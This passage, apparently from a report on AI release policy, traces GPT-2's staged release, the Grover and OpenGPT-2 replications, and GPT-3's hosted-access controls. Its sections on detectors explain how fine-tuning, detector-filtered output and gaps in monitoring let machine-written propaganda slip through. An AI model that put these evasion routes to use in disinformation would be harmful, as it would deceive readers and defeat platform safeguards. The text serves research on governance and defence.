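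OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and a few explicit plans, but no working code for doing so and no large-scale misuse. The people discussing it showed little understanding of the technology. OpenAI thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If so, OpenAI's warning drew the attention of people who might want to misuse the model but apparently lacked the ability.

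For the middle class of potential misusers, the report noted that programmers had already connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord. These tools had harmless uses, but malicious groups also organise on such sites. OpenAI judged the immediate risk to be minimal because turning such a tool into a working spam or propaganda operation takes time. It expected the risk to grow when someone offered an easy interface, since unskilled people could then do what had required a programmer.

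Forum monitoring reveals very little about the top class. Solaiman and colleagues thought these groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models. OpenAI could not spare significant resources to track such groups, so it left that work to governments and specialist firms. The researchers concluded that staged release would mainly affect the low and middle classes, which seems right. The absence of evidence of misuse also proves little about the top class, because a search of public forums would probably have found a clumsy spammer but no trace of a state agency that had trained its own model.

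### Four outside partners

OpenAI also gave the unreleased models to four research groups. Cornell studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by terrorists and extremists. The University of Texas at Austin studied detection of text from fine-tuned models, and the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. Some partners received the model under a legal agreement, some used it through a secure interface, and some may have had both. In this report's terms, this was a restricted release alongside the staged one.

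Under the template agreement, a partner could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on or make money from it. The partner had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was, in the report's words, "significantly limited".

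A developer would understandably want these terms, because a single leak would have ended the experiment. But they also let OpenAI stop a partner from publishing results that were evidence about OpenAI's own decision. Nothing suggests that it ever did. A university with cautious lawyers might still have hesitated to sign, and the report describes the negotiations as extensive.

### Did readers believe it?

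Kreps and McCain ran further surveys with the larger models. In one, they had each model write 20 continuations of the first paragraph or two of a real *New York Times* article, then showed readers the three or four most readable from each model. About 66% of readers found the 355-million model's articles credible, compared with around 75% for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the result for real *New York Times* articles. One article by the 774-million model scored higher than the real one.

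Picking the best samples makes sense if the attacker is a propaganda office, where an employee can throw away the failures. It says less about a spammer who wants thousands of articles and has no time to read them. So Kreps and McCain designed a follow-up without any human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three models from the first sentence of the real article on the North Korean ship, as in the earlier surveys. A program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read one story. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 10:

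| Model | Mean credibility score | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Only the first gain was statistically significant. If the researchers simply shifted the total down to fit the scale, a score of 6.91 means readers gave the largest model's stories nearly 3 out of 4 on each question. The best stories did improve a little with size. Nineteen readers gave full marks on all three questions to a story by the largest model, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

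Readers' comments suggest why the scores were so high. Many noticed mistakes and explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Others found one that they couldn't forgive, such as a story in which the United States and North Korea had already fought two nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but in their written comments nobody suggested that the author might not be human. (In 2019 few people would have thought of it.)

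The follow-up used stories about only one event. The published results include no score for a real article, so they only compare the models with one another. The sample was better educated and more Democratic than the American public. Kreps and McCain thought such readers might be harder to fool than average, which would make the scores too low, if anything.

OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to release the largest model. This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. That is a sensible way to judge a single release, but in a series, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer could in principle add a lot of risk in steps that each look small. OpenAI compared the last model with the 774-million model, which it had itself published three months before. Measured from the May release,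 the gain was 0.84, and most of that had come in August, when OpenAI was still describing itself as more cautious.

### Extremist text to order

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, at Middlebury's centre on terrorism and extremism, asked whether an extremist group could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce endless text in the group's voice. They thought such groups would care less about fake news than about flooding comment sections and forums, where it hardly matters whether a post makes perfect sense as long as it promotes their ideology.

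The researchers collected four sets of texts and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each. The white supremacist set consisted of manifestos by five men who had carried out or attempted mass shootings. The jihadist set consisted of translated speeches by the leader of Islamic State. The anarchist set included 22 issues of a radical magazine, and the Marxist-Leninist set included works by Lenin and Mao. The researchers had each copy complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then fed the last sentence of its answer back in, and repeated this until they had four passages. They made about 50 such texts per model.

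Nobody has a reliable measure of ideology, so the team used two indirect measures. They listed the words most distinctive of each model's output, and they used software to sort the texts into four groups by topic. Both methods separated the ideologies fairly well, and the vocabulary matched the sources. But the white supremacist model produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos quotes such arguments to rebut them. A published sample from the anarchist model is a muddled essay on income inequality that includes statistics and that few anarchists would recognise as their own.

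The experiment showed that fine-tuning easily produces text with the intended vocabulary and roughly the intended opinions. The team did not test whether the text would persuade anyone, but planned to survey experts and ordinary readers later. The result is still a reason not to rely on the published model's default behaviour when judging a release of weights, because an attacker can change that behaviour with a few documents.

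### Could software recognise it?

Machine-written propaganda would be less worrying if platforms could filter it out. In May OpenAI published a basic detector that uses only the words and pairs of words in a text. The researchers tested it on an even mix of GPT-2's output and human writing, where guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy fell from 88% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest, as the models' choice of words became more like people's.

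The detector's score depended heavily on how the software running the model chose words. When it chose only among the 40 most likely words at each step, the same detector scored 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. This restriction makes the text more predictable, and so easier for a machine to spot. But a separate study that OpenAI cites found that it makes the text harder for people to spot, presumably because it removes the strange words they would notice.

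By November OpenAI had built a better detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model designed to analyse text rather than generate it, to tell GPT-2's output from web pages. It was about 95% accurate on the largest model's text. It worked best on longer passages and needed around 70 words to exceed 90% accuracy, which is more than many social media posts contain. A detector trained on the largest model's text worked well on text from the smaller models, but one trained on a small model's text did poorly on text from larger ones. This supports OpenAI's decision to publish samples from the largest model early.

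An accuracy of 95% sounds high, but OpenAI considered it too low for a detector working alone. The reason is that most posts on a real platform come from people. Suppose that a platform checks 10,000 posts, that machines wrote 1% of them, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 machine-written posts | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 human-written posts | 495 | 9,405 |

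The detector catches 95 of the 100 machine-written posts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 posts by people, which is 495 posts. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged posts are therefore machine-written. If the platform deleted them all, it would remove about five posts by people for every machine-written one.

The same detector looks excellent on OpenAI's test, where half the texts were machine-written. Out of 10,000 texts in that mix, it would flag 4,750 correctly and 250 wrongly, so 95% of its flags would be right. The results differ only because the share of machine-written text, which statisticians call the base rate, is different.

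OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, the platform in the example would get about 100 correct flags and 10 false ones, which human moderators could check. The system would also have to stay accurate when people tried to evade it, and fine-tuning alone made the early detectors much less accurate. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a detector that relied on the original model fell to 76%.

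The Middlebury team found an even steeper drop when they tried the detector that came with Grover, a fake-news generator from another group. The detector missed most of the extremist text from the team's fine-tuned models, but it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing. The team therefore suggested that if it flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from one network of accounts, an investigator would have reason to suspect that a machine was writing them.

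This is a better plan than judging posts one at a time, provided that false alarms are much rarer than 1 or 2%. If the detector also flagged 1% of human posts, an honest network would look just as suspicious. The team's sample was too small to establish how rare false alarms are.

OpenAI suggested that platforms look beyond the text, at how fast an account posts, how many accounts share an internet address and who follows whom. Platforms already used these clues against human-run campaigns, and the clues still work when the writing is perfect. Solaiman and colleagues cite GLTR, a tool that helps people spot generated text by highlighting how predictable each word is. It raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. OpenAI also published its own detector, but conceded that attackers could use it to practise evading it.

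### The quarrel over the decision

The argument about the February decision was mostly over by the time this evidence existed. Jeremy Howard, a researcher who had helped develop the methods behind such models, wrote *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) the day after the announcement. He reports that academics in the field were largely hostile. They said GPT-2 was nothing special, mainly a bigger version of a known model, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract publicity.

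Howard thought the first complaint missed the point, because showing that something can be done often matters more than a clever new method. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, cited OpenAI's reported results in the online magazine The Gradient. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6, compared with 99 for the previous best model. Perplexity is roughly the number of likely words left to choose from, so lower is better, and people score between 1 and 2. GPT-2 was therefore a real advance in handling long passages, regardless of the publicity.

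The charge of hype is harder to judge because it concerns motives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had a more concrete complaint. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement but had given academics no access. Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. EFF objected that OpenAI had offered a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and that independent researchers could neither check the dangers nor work on remedies.

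On the evidence, EFF was right about February. The surveys, the extremism tests and most of the detection research came afterwards, and some depended on partners OpenAI recruited later. OpenAI might fairly have replied that such studies take months and that it couldn't unpublish the model if the results were bad. That would justify a delay, but it doesn't explain why journalists were among the first to see the model.

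EFF also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. Nobody can repair society's weakness for fake news in the same way, and OpenAI had named no date for publishing. Howard found the comparison more helpful. He valued the warning period itself, and expected at least a couple of months to pass before anyone else had a working copy.

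The Gradient also published *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, in which one of its editors, Hugh Zhang, argues against the decision. He divides dangerous technologies into destructive ones, like nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, like photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but a doctored photograph loses most of its power to deceive once people know how easily anyone can make one. Zhang thinks this is why Photoshop did so little damage. On this view, the best defence against GPT-2 was to let everybody try it.

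Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showcase story about a herd of unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He first argued that the unselected samples were much worse. After one of GPT-2's creators pointed out that he had linked to the wrong page, Zhang added a correction saying that they were much closer to the showcase than he had thought. The later surveys further weakened this part of his case, since readers forgave worse mistakes than the inconsistent number of horns.

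His other argument concerned science. Researchers build on one another's models and check surprising results by running them. Shevlane's thesis explains that this matters especially in AI because the best description of a model is the model itself. A biologist who withholds a sample still gives readers the paper, but readers of a language model paper published without the weights have to trust its authors. EFF also feared that other companies would copy OpenAI and use safety as an excuse for secrecy. The November release met much of this objection by letting anyone test the full model, but not all of it, because the final report's timeline lists only a portion of the training data among the things OpenAI published.

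Zelikman defended the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried most about astroturfing. Faked public comments on American internet rules had been easy to recognise because so many used the same template, and GPT-2 would remove that giveaway. He rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that people can learn to distrust photographs because they mostly use them to support what someone has said, whereas they tell each other nearly everything in words. He thought that if any comment might come from a machine, websites would have to verify every user or give up on open discussion.

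He did not expect secrecy to last, and guessed that a copy would be online within months. His main argument was that researchers would one day face a model whose release could do grave harm, and that they would handle it better if they had already practised on a case where little was at stake. This defence doesn't require GPT-2 to have been very dangerous, and it is close to what OpenAI had said about its experiment. Its weakness is that such practice also means lost research and lost trust. If a warning turns out to have been exaggerated, people may take the next one less seriously.

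Howard's figures weakened both the case for withholding the model and the case for releasing it. He estimated that renting 80 graphics chips for a month would cost about $50,000, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone who bought eight chips instead could do the same work in ten months for around $20,000. Withholding the model therefore shut out students and small companies, but would hardly stop a government that wanted to sway an election. However, the cost also meant that withholding it gave a few months' warning. Howard remained undecided, because releasing the model would bring misuse sooner and withholding it would leave fewer people able to build defences.

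The critics and defenders were close to agreement on two practical points. EFF wanted academics to have the full model, and Zelikman would have shared it with non-profit institutions under contract. Zhang was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI named a date. OpenAI moved towards the first suggestion when it took on its partners, though there were only four. It never named an exact date, and the closest it came was "a few months", in August.

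### From one case to general norms

OpenAI ended its final report with three recommendations for other developers. The first was to build frameworks for weighing benefits against harms, which its own staff had found difficult before publication. The second was to make it easier for outsiders to help assess a model. Negotiating a separate contract with each partner had been slow, so OpenAI suggested vetting researchers once and then letting them study several models, much as geneticists do with shared data. But more partners would mean more risk of a leak, and private sharing could leave out researchers who can't afford to train their own models.

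Its third recommendation was that laboratories should talk to each other about unpublished work. In early 2019 OpenAI didn't know whether or how soon others would release similar models, and later it was largely unable to find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had got. This uncertainty about rivals makes a head start hard to plan. Companies have obvious reasons to keep such work private, and antitrust law and trade secrets would limit what even willing companies could share.

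OpenAI took these questions to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies. They held a discussion on publication in March 2019 and began a joint project in June. The project led to Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which calls the release of GPT-2 a pilot and makes six recommendations. Individual researchers should write about the possible consequences of their work and discuss them with colleagues. Heads of laboratories should review them early, when a project can still change course, and praise people who point out risks. Conferences and journals should expect authors to discuss consequences, and should set up a separate review for papers that may be too dangerous to publish in full.

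In this scheme, staged release is only one of several remedies for a paper that fails the separate review, along with cutting out sensitive details and giving the code only to vetted people. The Partnership wanted such measures to be rare, since open publication is the responsible course for most research. This gave staged release a smaller role than OpenAI had envisaged in August 2019, when it hoped that staged release and partnerships would be a "key foundation" of responsible publication.

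The white paper is more careful about incentives than OpenAI had been. It argues that if a conference rejected papers because of the dangers their authors described, authors would learn to describe fewer. Reviewers should therefore credit honest discussion of risk and leave others to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The paper also asks authors to focus on what their work adds to existing capabilities, which is again marginal risk. It acknowledges that a published list of misuses could guide attackers or lead researchers to think they had foreseen everything.

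Much of what OpenAI had asked for remained undone. The Partnership suggested sorting research by level of danger, as biologists do with their laboratories, but left others to define the levels. It also raised, with doubts, the idea of an advisory board like the American NSABB. Such a board would have authority in only one country, and the NSABB had recommended cutting details from a paper, then reversed itself after the authors revised it. Between 2019 and 2021, Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community about attempts like these and found minor successes, slow progress overall and a good deal of resistance from researchers.

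The white paper was also mainly about publishing research. Partnership on AI acknowledged that the line between sharing an AI result and launching a product is often unclear, and left rules for products to later work. When the white paper came out in May 2021, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-2's successor for almost a year.

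## Grover and the copies of GPT-2: the case for releasing the generator

In late May 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its two largest models, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a language model as large as the biggest GPT-2 and better at writing fake news. They shared OpenAI's worry about misuse, but thought it more dangerous to keep such a model from researchers than to release it, because their best tool for detecting machine-written propaganda was the model that wrote it.

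### How Grover writes an article

In computer security, defenders often work out what an attacker would do by building the attack themselves, a practice called threat modelling. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, applied it to propaganda. They reasoned that a propagandist needs articles that promote a particular message, and GPT-2 was hard to steer. So they trained Grover to predict some fields of a news article from the others. The fields were website, date, authors, headline and body.

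A user can fill in whichever fields of an article they like and have Grover write the rest. Someone who wants an anti-vaccine article supplies a date, a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism" and a website whose style Grover should imitate. Grover writes the article and makes up an author, and can then replace the headline with one that suits the text better.

Grover had the same design as GPT-2 and came in three of the same sizes. The team trained it on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 websites. Training the largest version took two weeks and cost about $25,000, and collecting the data cost $10,000.

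To see whether people would trust Grover's articles, the team paid raters to score four kinds of article: real news, Grover's imitations of it, articles from known propaganda sites, and Grover's versions of those. There were 100 of each, and three people rated each article. Grover's news scored lower than real news, but its propaganda scored 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, against 2.19 for the human-written originals, a statistically significant difference.

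That result is less alarming than it sounds. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which depends largely on style, and propaganda sites may be badly written. Grover's articles also matched their headlines slightly less well than the human-written propaganda did. Still, Grover could give propagandists polished writing that they would otherwise have to pay for.

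### Using Grover to catch Grover

The team then fine-tuned Grover to detect whether a human or a machine had written an article. Each detector was trained on 5,000 articles of each kind and tested on an even mix of new ones, so guessing would score 50%. Grover was 92% accurate when its own largest version had written the machine articles. The paper's summary gives 73% for the best detector built from another model, but the highest such figure in its results table is 70%.

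The comparison flatters Grover, because its best detector was also several times larger than the others. These are the scores against text from the largest Grover, arranged by the approximate size of the detector:

| Detector built from | 124 million parameters | 355 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 71.3% | 79.5% | 91.6% |
| GPT-2 | 67.7% | 70.1% | Not tested |
| BERT, a model for analysing text | 67.2% | 68.0% | Not tested |

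Grover led models of the same size by four to ten percentage points. The obvious rival to the largest Grover was the full GPT-2, which OpenAI had not released.

Even so, some advantage remains, which Zellers and colleagues attribute to the way generators choose words. Software that picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities will sometimes pick a bad one, and the text drifts further from human writing as it goes on. A common remedy is to choose only from the most likely words, for example those that together account for 96% of the probability. But people also use unlikely words. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the chance that a human article of 500 tokens contained none from the remaining 4% would be 0.96<sup>500</sup>, or about one in 700 million. Their complete absence reveals that a machine wrote the text, and a copy of Grover can readily detect this because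 it has nearly the same list of unlikely words.

The detector's accuracy fell to the level of guessing in a more realistic test, where it had only a few examples from the attacker's model. Adding thousands of articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to around 78%. This is decent evidence that defenders benefit from having a generator of the same family, even a weaker one.

### Do defenders need the weights?

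Rowan Zellers, the lead author, made the wider case in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought existing models were too weak and too hard to control to do much damage, and that a serious adversary could afford to train a bigger one anyway. Researchers therefore needed the weights of the strongest available generator, he argued, so they could study it before that happened. He considered letting researchers query the model without giving them the weights, but expected this either to let attackers in or to hamper work on defences.

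His prediction about bigger models also weakens his argument. In his team's tests, detection accuracy fell below 81% whenever the generator was larger than the detector. Publishing Grover would therefore give limited protection against an adversary who had trained a larger model. It would still help researchers learn how detection fails.

In OpenAI's final report on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing generators has benefits, but objected that release "enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". They also reported contrary evidence, as their 95% detector, built on RoBERTa rather than on a generator, was consistently more accurate than one built from a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity. One likely reason is that RoBERTa can use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT-2 can use only the words before it.

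The two teams used different texts and different rival models, so neither result refutes the other. But OpenAI's result shows that a defender can detect generated text well with a large sample of the generator's output and no copy of the generator. OpenAI had published such a sample in May. However, a fixed sample can't show how the text changes after an attacker fine-tunes the model, and fine-tuning had defeated Grover's detector in the Middlebury tests. Someone on the defending side needs the weights to study those changes.

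This argument supports giving the weights to defenders, and the Grover team roughly did that at first. It published its training code, the smaller generators and detectors of every size. Researchers had to apply for the largest generator, and more than 30 teams got it. The checks were thin. Zellers told Shevlane that he would search Google for an applicant's name, and that a university email address helped. He admitted in The Gradient that the process took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules on its own. The team dropped the application form on 17 September 2019 and let anyone download the largest model, according to the code page for *Grover*.

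Publishing the detectors carried some risk too. The project's web page, *Grover* (University of Washington, 2019), acknowledges that a strong detector of this kind will also be a strong generator. Shevlane raises the possibility that an attacker could recover the withheld generator from the published detector, which was adapted from it.

### A student changes his mind

Withholding GPT-2 could only work if nobody else rebuilt it. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first to announce that he had. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes about 200 hours of work, mostly in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. He had never used this type of model before. Google lent him the specialised chips for free under a programme for researchers. When Shevlane interviewed him, Leahy valued that computing at about $43,000.

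On 6 June Leahy wrote that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He distrusted OpenAI, which he saw as a big organisation hoarding information, and he told Shevlane that its secrecy had made copying GPT-2 more attractive. OpenAI's staff spoke to him the next day and explained the possible misuses in more detail than they had in public. He learned from them but was still inclined to publish.

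Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, persuaded Leahy with a different argument. Shlegeris did not think that releasing Leahy's model would do much harm. But he wanted future developers of far more dangerous systems to be able to take their time without ridicule or pressure from rivals, and he saw GPT-2 as a chance to establish that custom. Leahy agreed at once, and on 13 June he announced that he would keep the model private.

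By then he also knew that his copy was poor. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, its perplexity was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) says that it was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model. Withholding it therefore protected almost nobody directly, but he thought it was valuable as an example. The copy may have been close to working, though. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data.

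### OpenGPT-2

On 22 August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released the weights of OpenGPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its perplexity scores, as they reported them, were generally a little worse than those of the largest GPT-2 and better than those of the second largest.

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the price of the computing at about $50,000, though the students, who had no experience with language models, used Google's chips for free, as Leahy had. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that if they could copy it, an overwhelming number of other people could too. They also cited Grover as proof that defenders need generators. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model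 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

The students had help that a typical spammer would lack. Someone at their university knew the head of Google's programme. They also started from Grover's code and kept most of its settings. The Grover team had withheld its largest generator but published the instructions for training one. Within three months, the students had used those instructions to produce a public copy of the model that OpenAI was withholding.

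Google had its own reasons to help the students. Gokaslan told Shevlane that models like GPT-2 were good marketing for Google's chips, because for a while they were much easier to train on those chips than on any others. He said Google's staff asked the students to release the model quietly. OpenAI was trying to coordinate a delay among researchers, but Google benefited from every copy because it sold computing power.

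The students' work had benefits unrelated to security. To train the model, they had rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished collection of web pages, and they shared their version. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that people were downloading it close to 500,000 times a month.

### How much time did OpenAI gain?

The dates show how the head-start rule applies to GPT-2:

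| Date in 2019 | Event | Time since OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Grover announced; researchers can ask for the largest version | 3½ months |
| 1 July | Leahy's planned release, cancelled in June | 4½ months |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2 published | 6 months |
| 17 September | Largest Grover open to everyone | 7 months |
| 5 November | Largest GPT-2 published | Almost 9 months |

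If OpenGPT-2 counts as equal to GPT-2, the head start was six months, and the last eleven weeks of OpenAI's delay did not extend it. Shevlane estimates four to seven months. The lower figure would apply to an attacker who got the largest Grover by posing as a researcher. If Leahy's copy had been good and he had released it as planned, everyone would have had a model equal to GPT-2 after four and a half months.

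Six months was longer than critics who called the delay futile had expected, but defenders still didn't finish in time. Grover's detectors were available from early summer, but OpenAI's stronger detector came out with the last model in November, well after OpenGPT-2. The copy may have mattered little in practice, because OpenAI had already published the 774-million-parameter model that August, and readers later found its stories almost as credible as the largest model's.

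Delays of this kind also get harder to sustain as computing becomes cheaper. Willison (2024) notes in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by May 2024, anyone renting the right server could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for $20.

### When publishing helps the defence

Many people who published generators in 2019 borrowed their reasoning from computer security. Gokaslan pointed out that researchers who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it, far less time than OpenAI waited. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison holds.

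They start with what attackers gain from publication. It makes little difference to people who would have found the knowledge anyway or who lack the skill to use it, and matters most to the people in between. The size of that middle group depends on what the researchers publish. A paper with a new idea helps experts who would not have thought of it, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and weights help people who can't pay for the training. The ease of copying GPT-2 therefore proves less than Gokaslan and Cohen thought. It shows that skilled people with a lot of computing power could get the model without its release, but most spammers and cranks lack both the skill and the computing power.

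On the other side, publication helps defenders if they didn't already have the knowledge, if someone can turn it into a fix, and if the fix spreads quickly and cheaply. Applied to the two cases, the main questions come out quite differently:

| Question | A flaw in a program | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Often, because programs have many flaws to find | Some governments could; many other attackers could not |
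| Can someone make a fix? | Usually within weeks, and it removes the flaw | Detectors catch part of it, and attackers can adapt |
| How fast does the fix spread? | Through automatic updates, or at once on a website | Quickly if a platform filters posts; slowly if readers must change their habits |

In 2020, before AI models began finding software flaws in large numbers, publishing a flaw therefore tended to help defenders, at least if the maker had been warned first. Some security flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. There was no simple fix short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

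Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often more like the locks, because it exploits habits that people have good reasons to keep. They mention criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and they would lose something useful if they stopped. Telling readers to distrust whatever they read would do similar harm, because they would come to distrust true reports too.

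Defensive tools can help attackers as well. The Grover team found that if someone ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept only those that passed, the detector struggled to catch them until it had trained on many of them. The defenders best placed to use a detector, such as Facebook, had the staff and money to build their own generator, so publishing Grover probably helped university researchers more than the platforms.

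Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help misuse more than defence in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out all the other benefits of openness, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish. They also don't say how much each factor on their list counts, so Zellers could accept the whole list and still give detection more weight than they do. In its first months, Grover's team gave detectors to everyone and the strongest generator to researchers. For text generators in 2019, the list seems to favour that approach, but with better vetting and without releasing the training code.

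Shevlane and Dafoe's account conflicts with the head-start rule on how to treat a rival's release. Under the rule, such a release limits what a delay can achieve. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore the likelihood that someone else will publish, and to ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The rule is the better guide to what one developer's delay will achieve, but the events of 2019 show why they object to deciding that way. The Brown students argued that their copy was not unique. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model than GPT-2. The Grover team then opened its largest model to everyone and cited the other large models already available. An OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of such models had contributed to OpenAI's own final release of GPT-2. Leahy had asked himself the question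 about the whole field in June, which is why he thought even a copy that barely worked was worth keeping private.

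## GPT-3: access through a company's servers

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in stages but did not publish the weights of its successor, GPT-3. It described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, and on 11 June it invited people to apply for access through an API, while the model stayed on OpenAI's servers.

GPT-3's largest version had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. People could also adapt it without fine-tuning. For example, a user could type a few English words with their French translations, then a new English word, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern. This made hosting practical, since most users no longer needed the weights to fit the model to their task, but it also let propagandists adapt the model without knowing how to train one.

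OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for hosting the model. The first was that selling access would help pay for its research. The others were that few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and that a host could respond to misuse by changing who had access. Shevlane reports in his thesis that the API began in early 2020 as an internal tool for OpenAI's staff, who soon thought it might make a product. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company the year before, and one employee told Shevlane that this gave them "a slight incentive to try and make some money".

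The researchers had hoped to avoid attention. They delayed the paper and, according to the same employee, tried to make it long and dull. Then in July early users of the API began posting what GPT-3 could do, and it became one of the most publicised AI systems up to that time.

### Six controls

**Application.** People who wanted access filled in a form about their background and their reasons, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*. This could keep out casual abusers, but not someone who knew a person with access. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, got a PhD student to run his prompts. For two weeks he posted about one self-help article a day without disclosing that GPT-3 had written them, and one reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Shevlane found that Porr stopped by choice, not because OpenAI noticed.

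**Use-case review.** Developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application. OpenAI asked how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with misuse. The review could stop a spam tool, or an app that gave strangers GPT-3's full abilities. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably pass. The review didn't cover what an approved user typed in private.

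**Rate limits and quotas** capped how fast and how much each customer could generate. The price hardly restrained anyone. In early 2022 a dollar bought very roughly 10,000 words from the largest model, so 100,000 fake comments, at 50 words each for prompt and answer together, would have cost about $500. With a quota, the same campaign needed either many accounts or a request for a higher limit, which staff could question. Quotas also made it harder to copy GPT-3 by training another model on its answers.

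OpenAI gave developers a free content filter that flagged toxic output. It helped well-meaning companies keep abuse out of their products, but did little to stop developers who wanted the abuse.

**Monitoring.** By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read, so OpenAI built software to look for particular misuses, such as election propaganda. In April OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. It had the game's makers add a filter, but players complained that the filter also flagged harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Monitoring works best when the text reveals the misuse. It is less suited to cases like Porr's, where the articles were harmless in themselves and the deception was posting them without a label saying that GPT-3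 wrote them.

OpenAI could withdraw access from anyone it caught using GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing. The other controls relied on this threat, but OpenAI could act only on misuse it noticed.

### Structured access

Shevlane calls this arrangement "structured access" and treats GPT-3 as an early example. It requires use controls, which determine who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own copy. GPT-2 doesn't qualify, in his view, because OpenAI had no control over what people did with the versions it published.

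He argues that a developer who hosts a model can avoid choosing between publishing and withholding it. OpenAI had to make a single decision about GPT-2, weighing all its good uses against all its bad ones, but could decide about each use of GPT-3 separately. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 allowed keyword extraction and forbade spam, while it judged tools for writing social media posts case by case.

Hosting also let OpenAI learn from people using its best model. An employee told Shevlane that staff had tried to make GPT-3 write software, and that outside users then got much better code from it. Koplin's list of threats from text generators had also left out code, so limited use revealed something that forecasting had missed.

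Providing access this way only partly avoids the problem, though. OpenAI still had to write rules separating good uses from bad, which staff found hard to do in legal language. The arrangement also depends on nobody publishing an equally good model without controls. And anyone could still use the ideas in the research paper to build a similar model.

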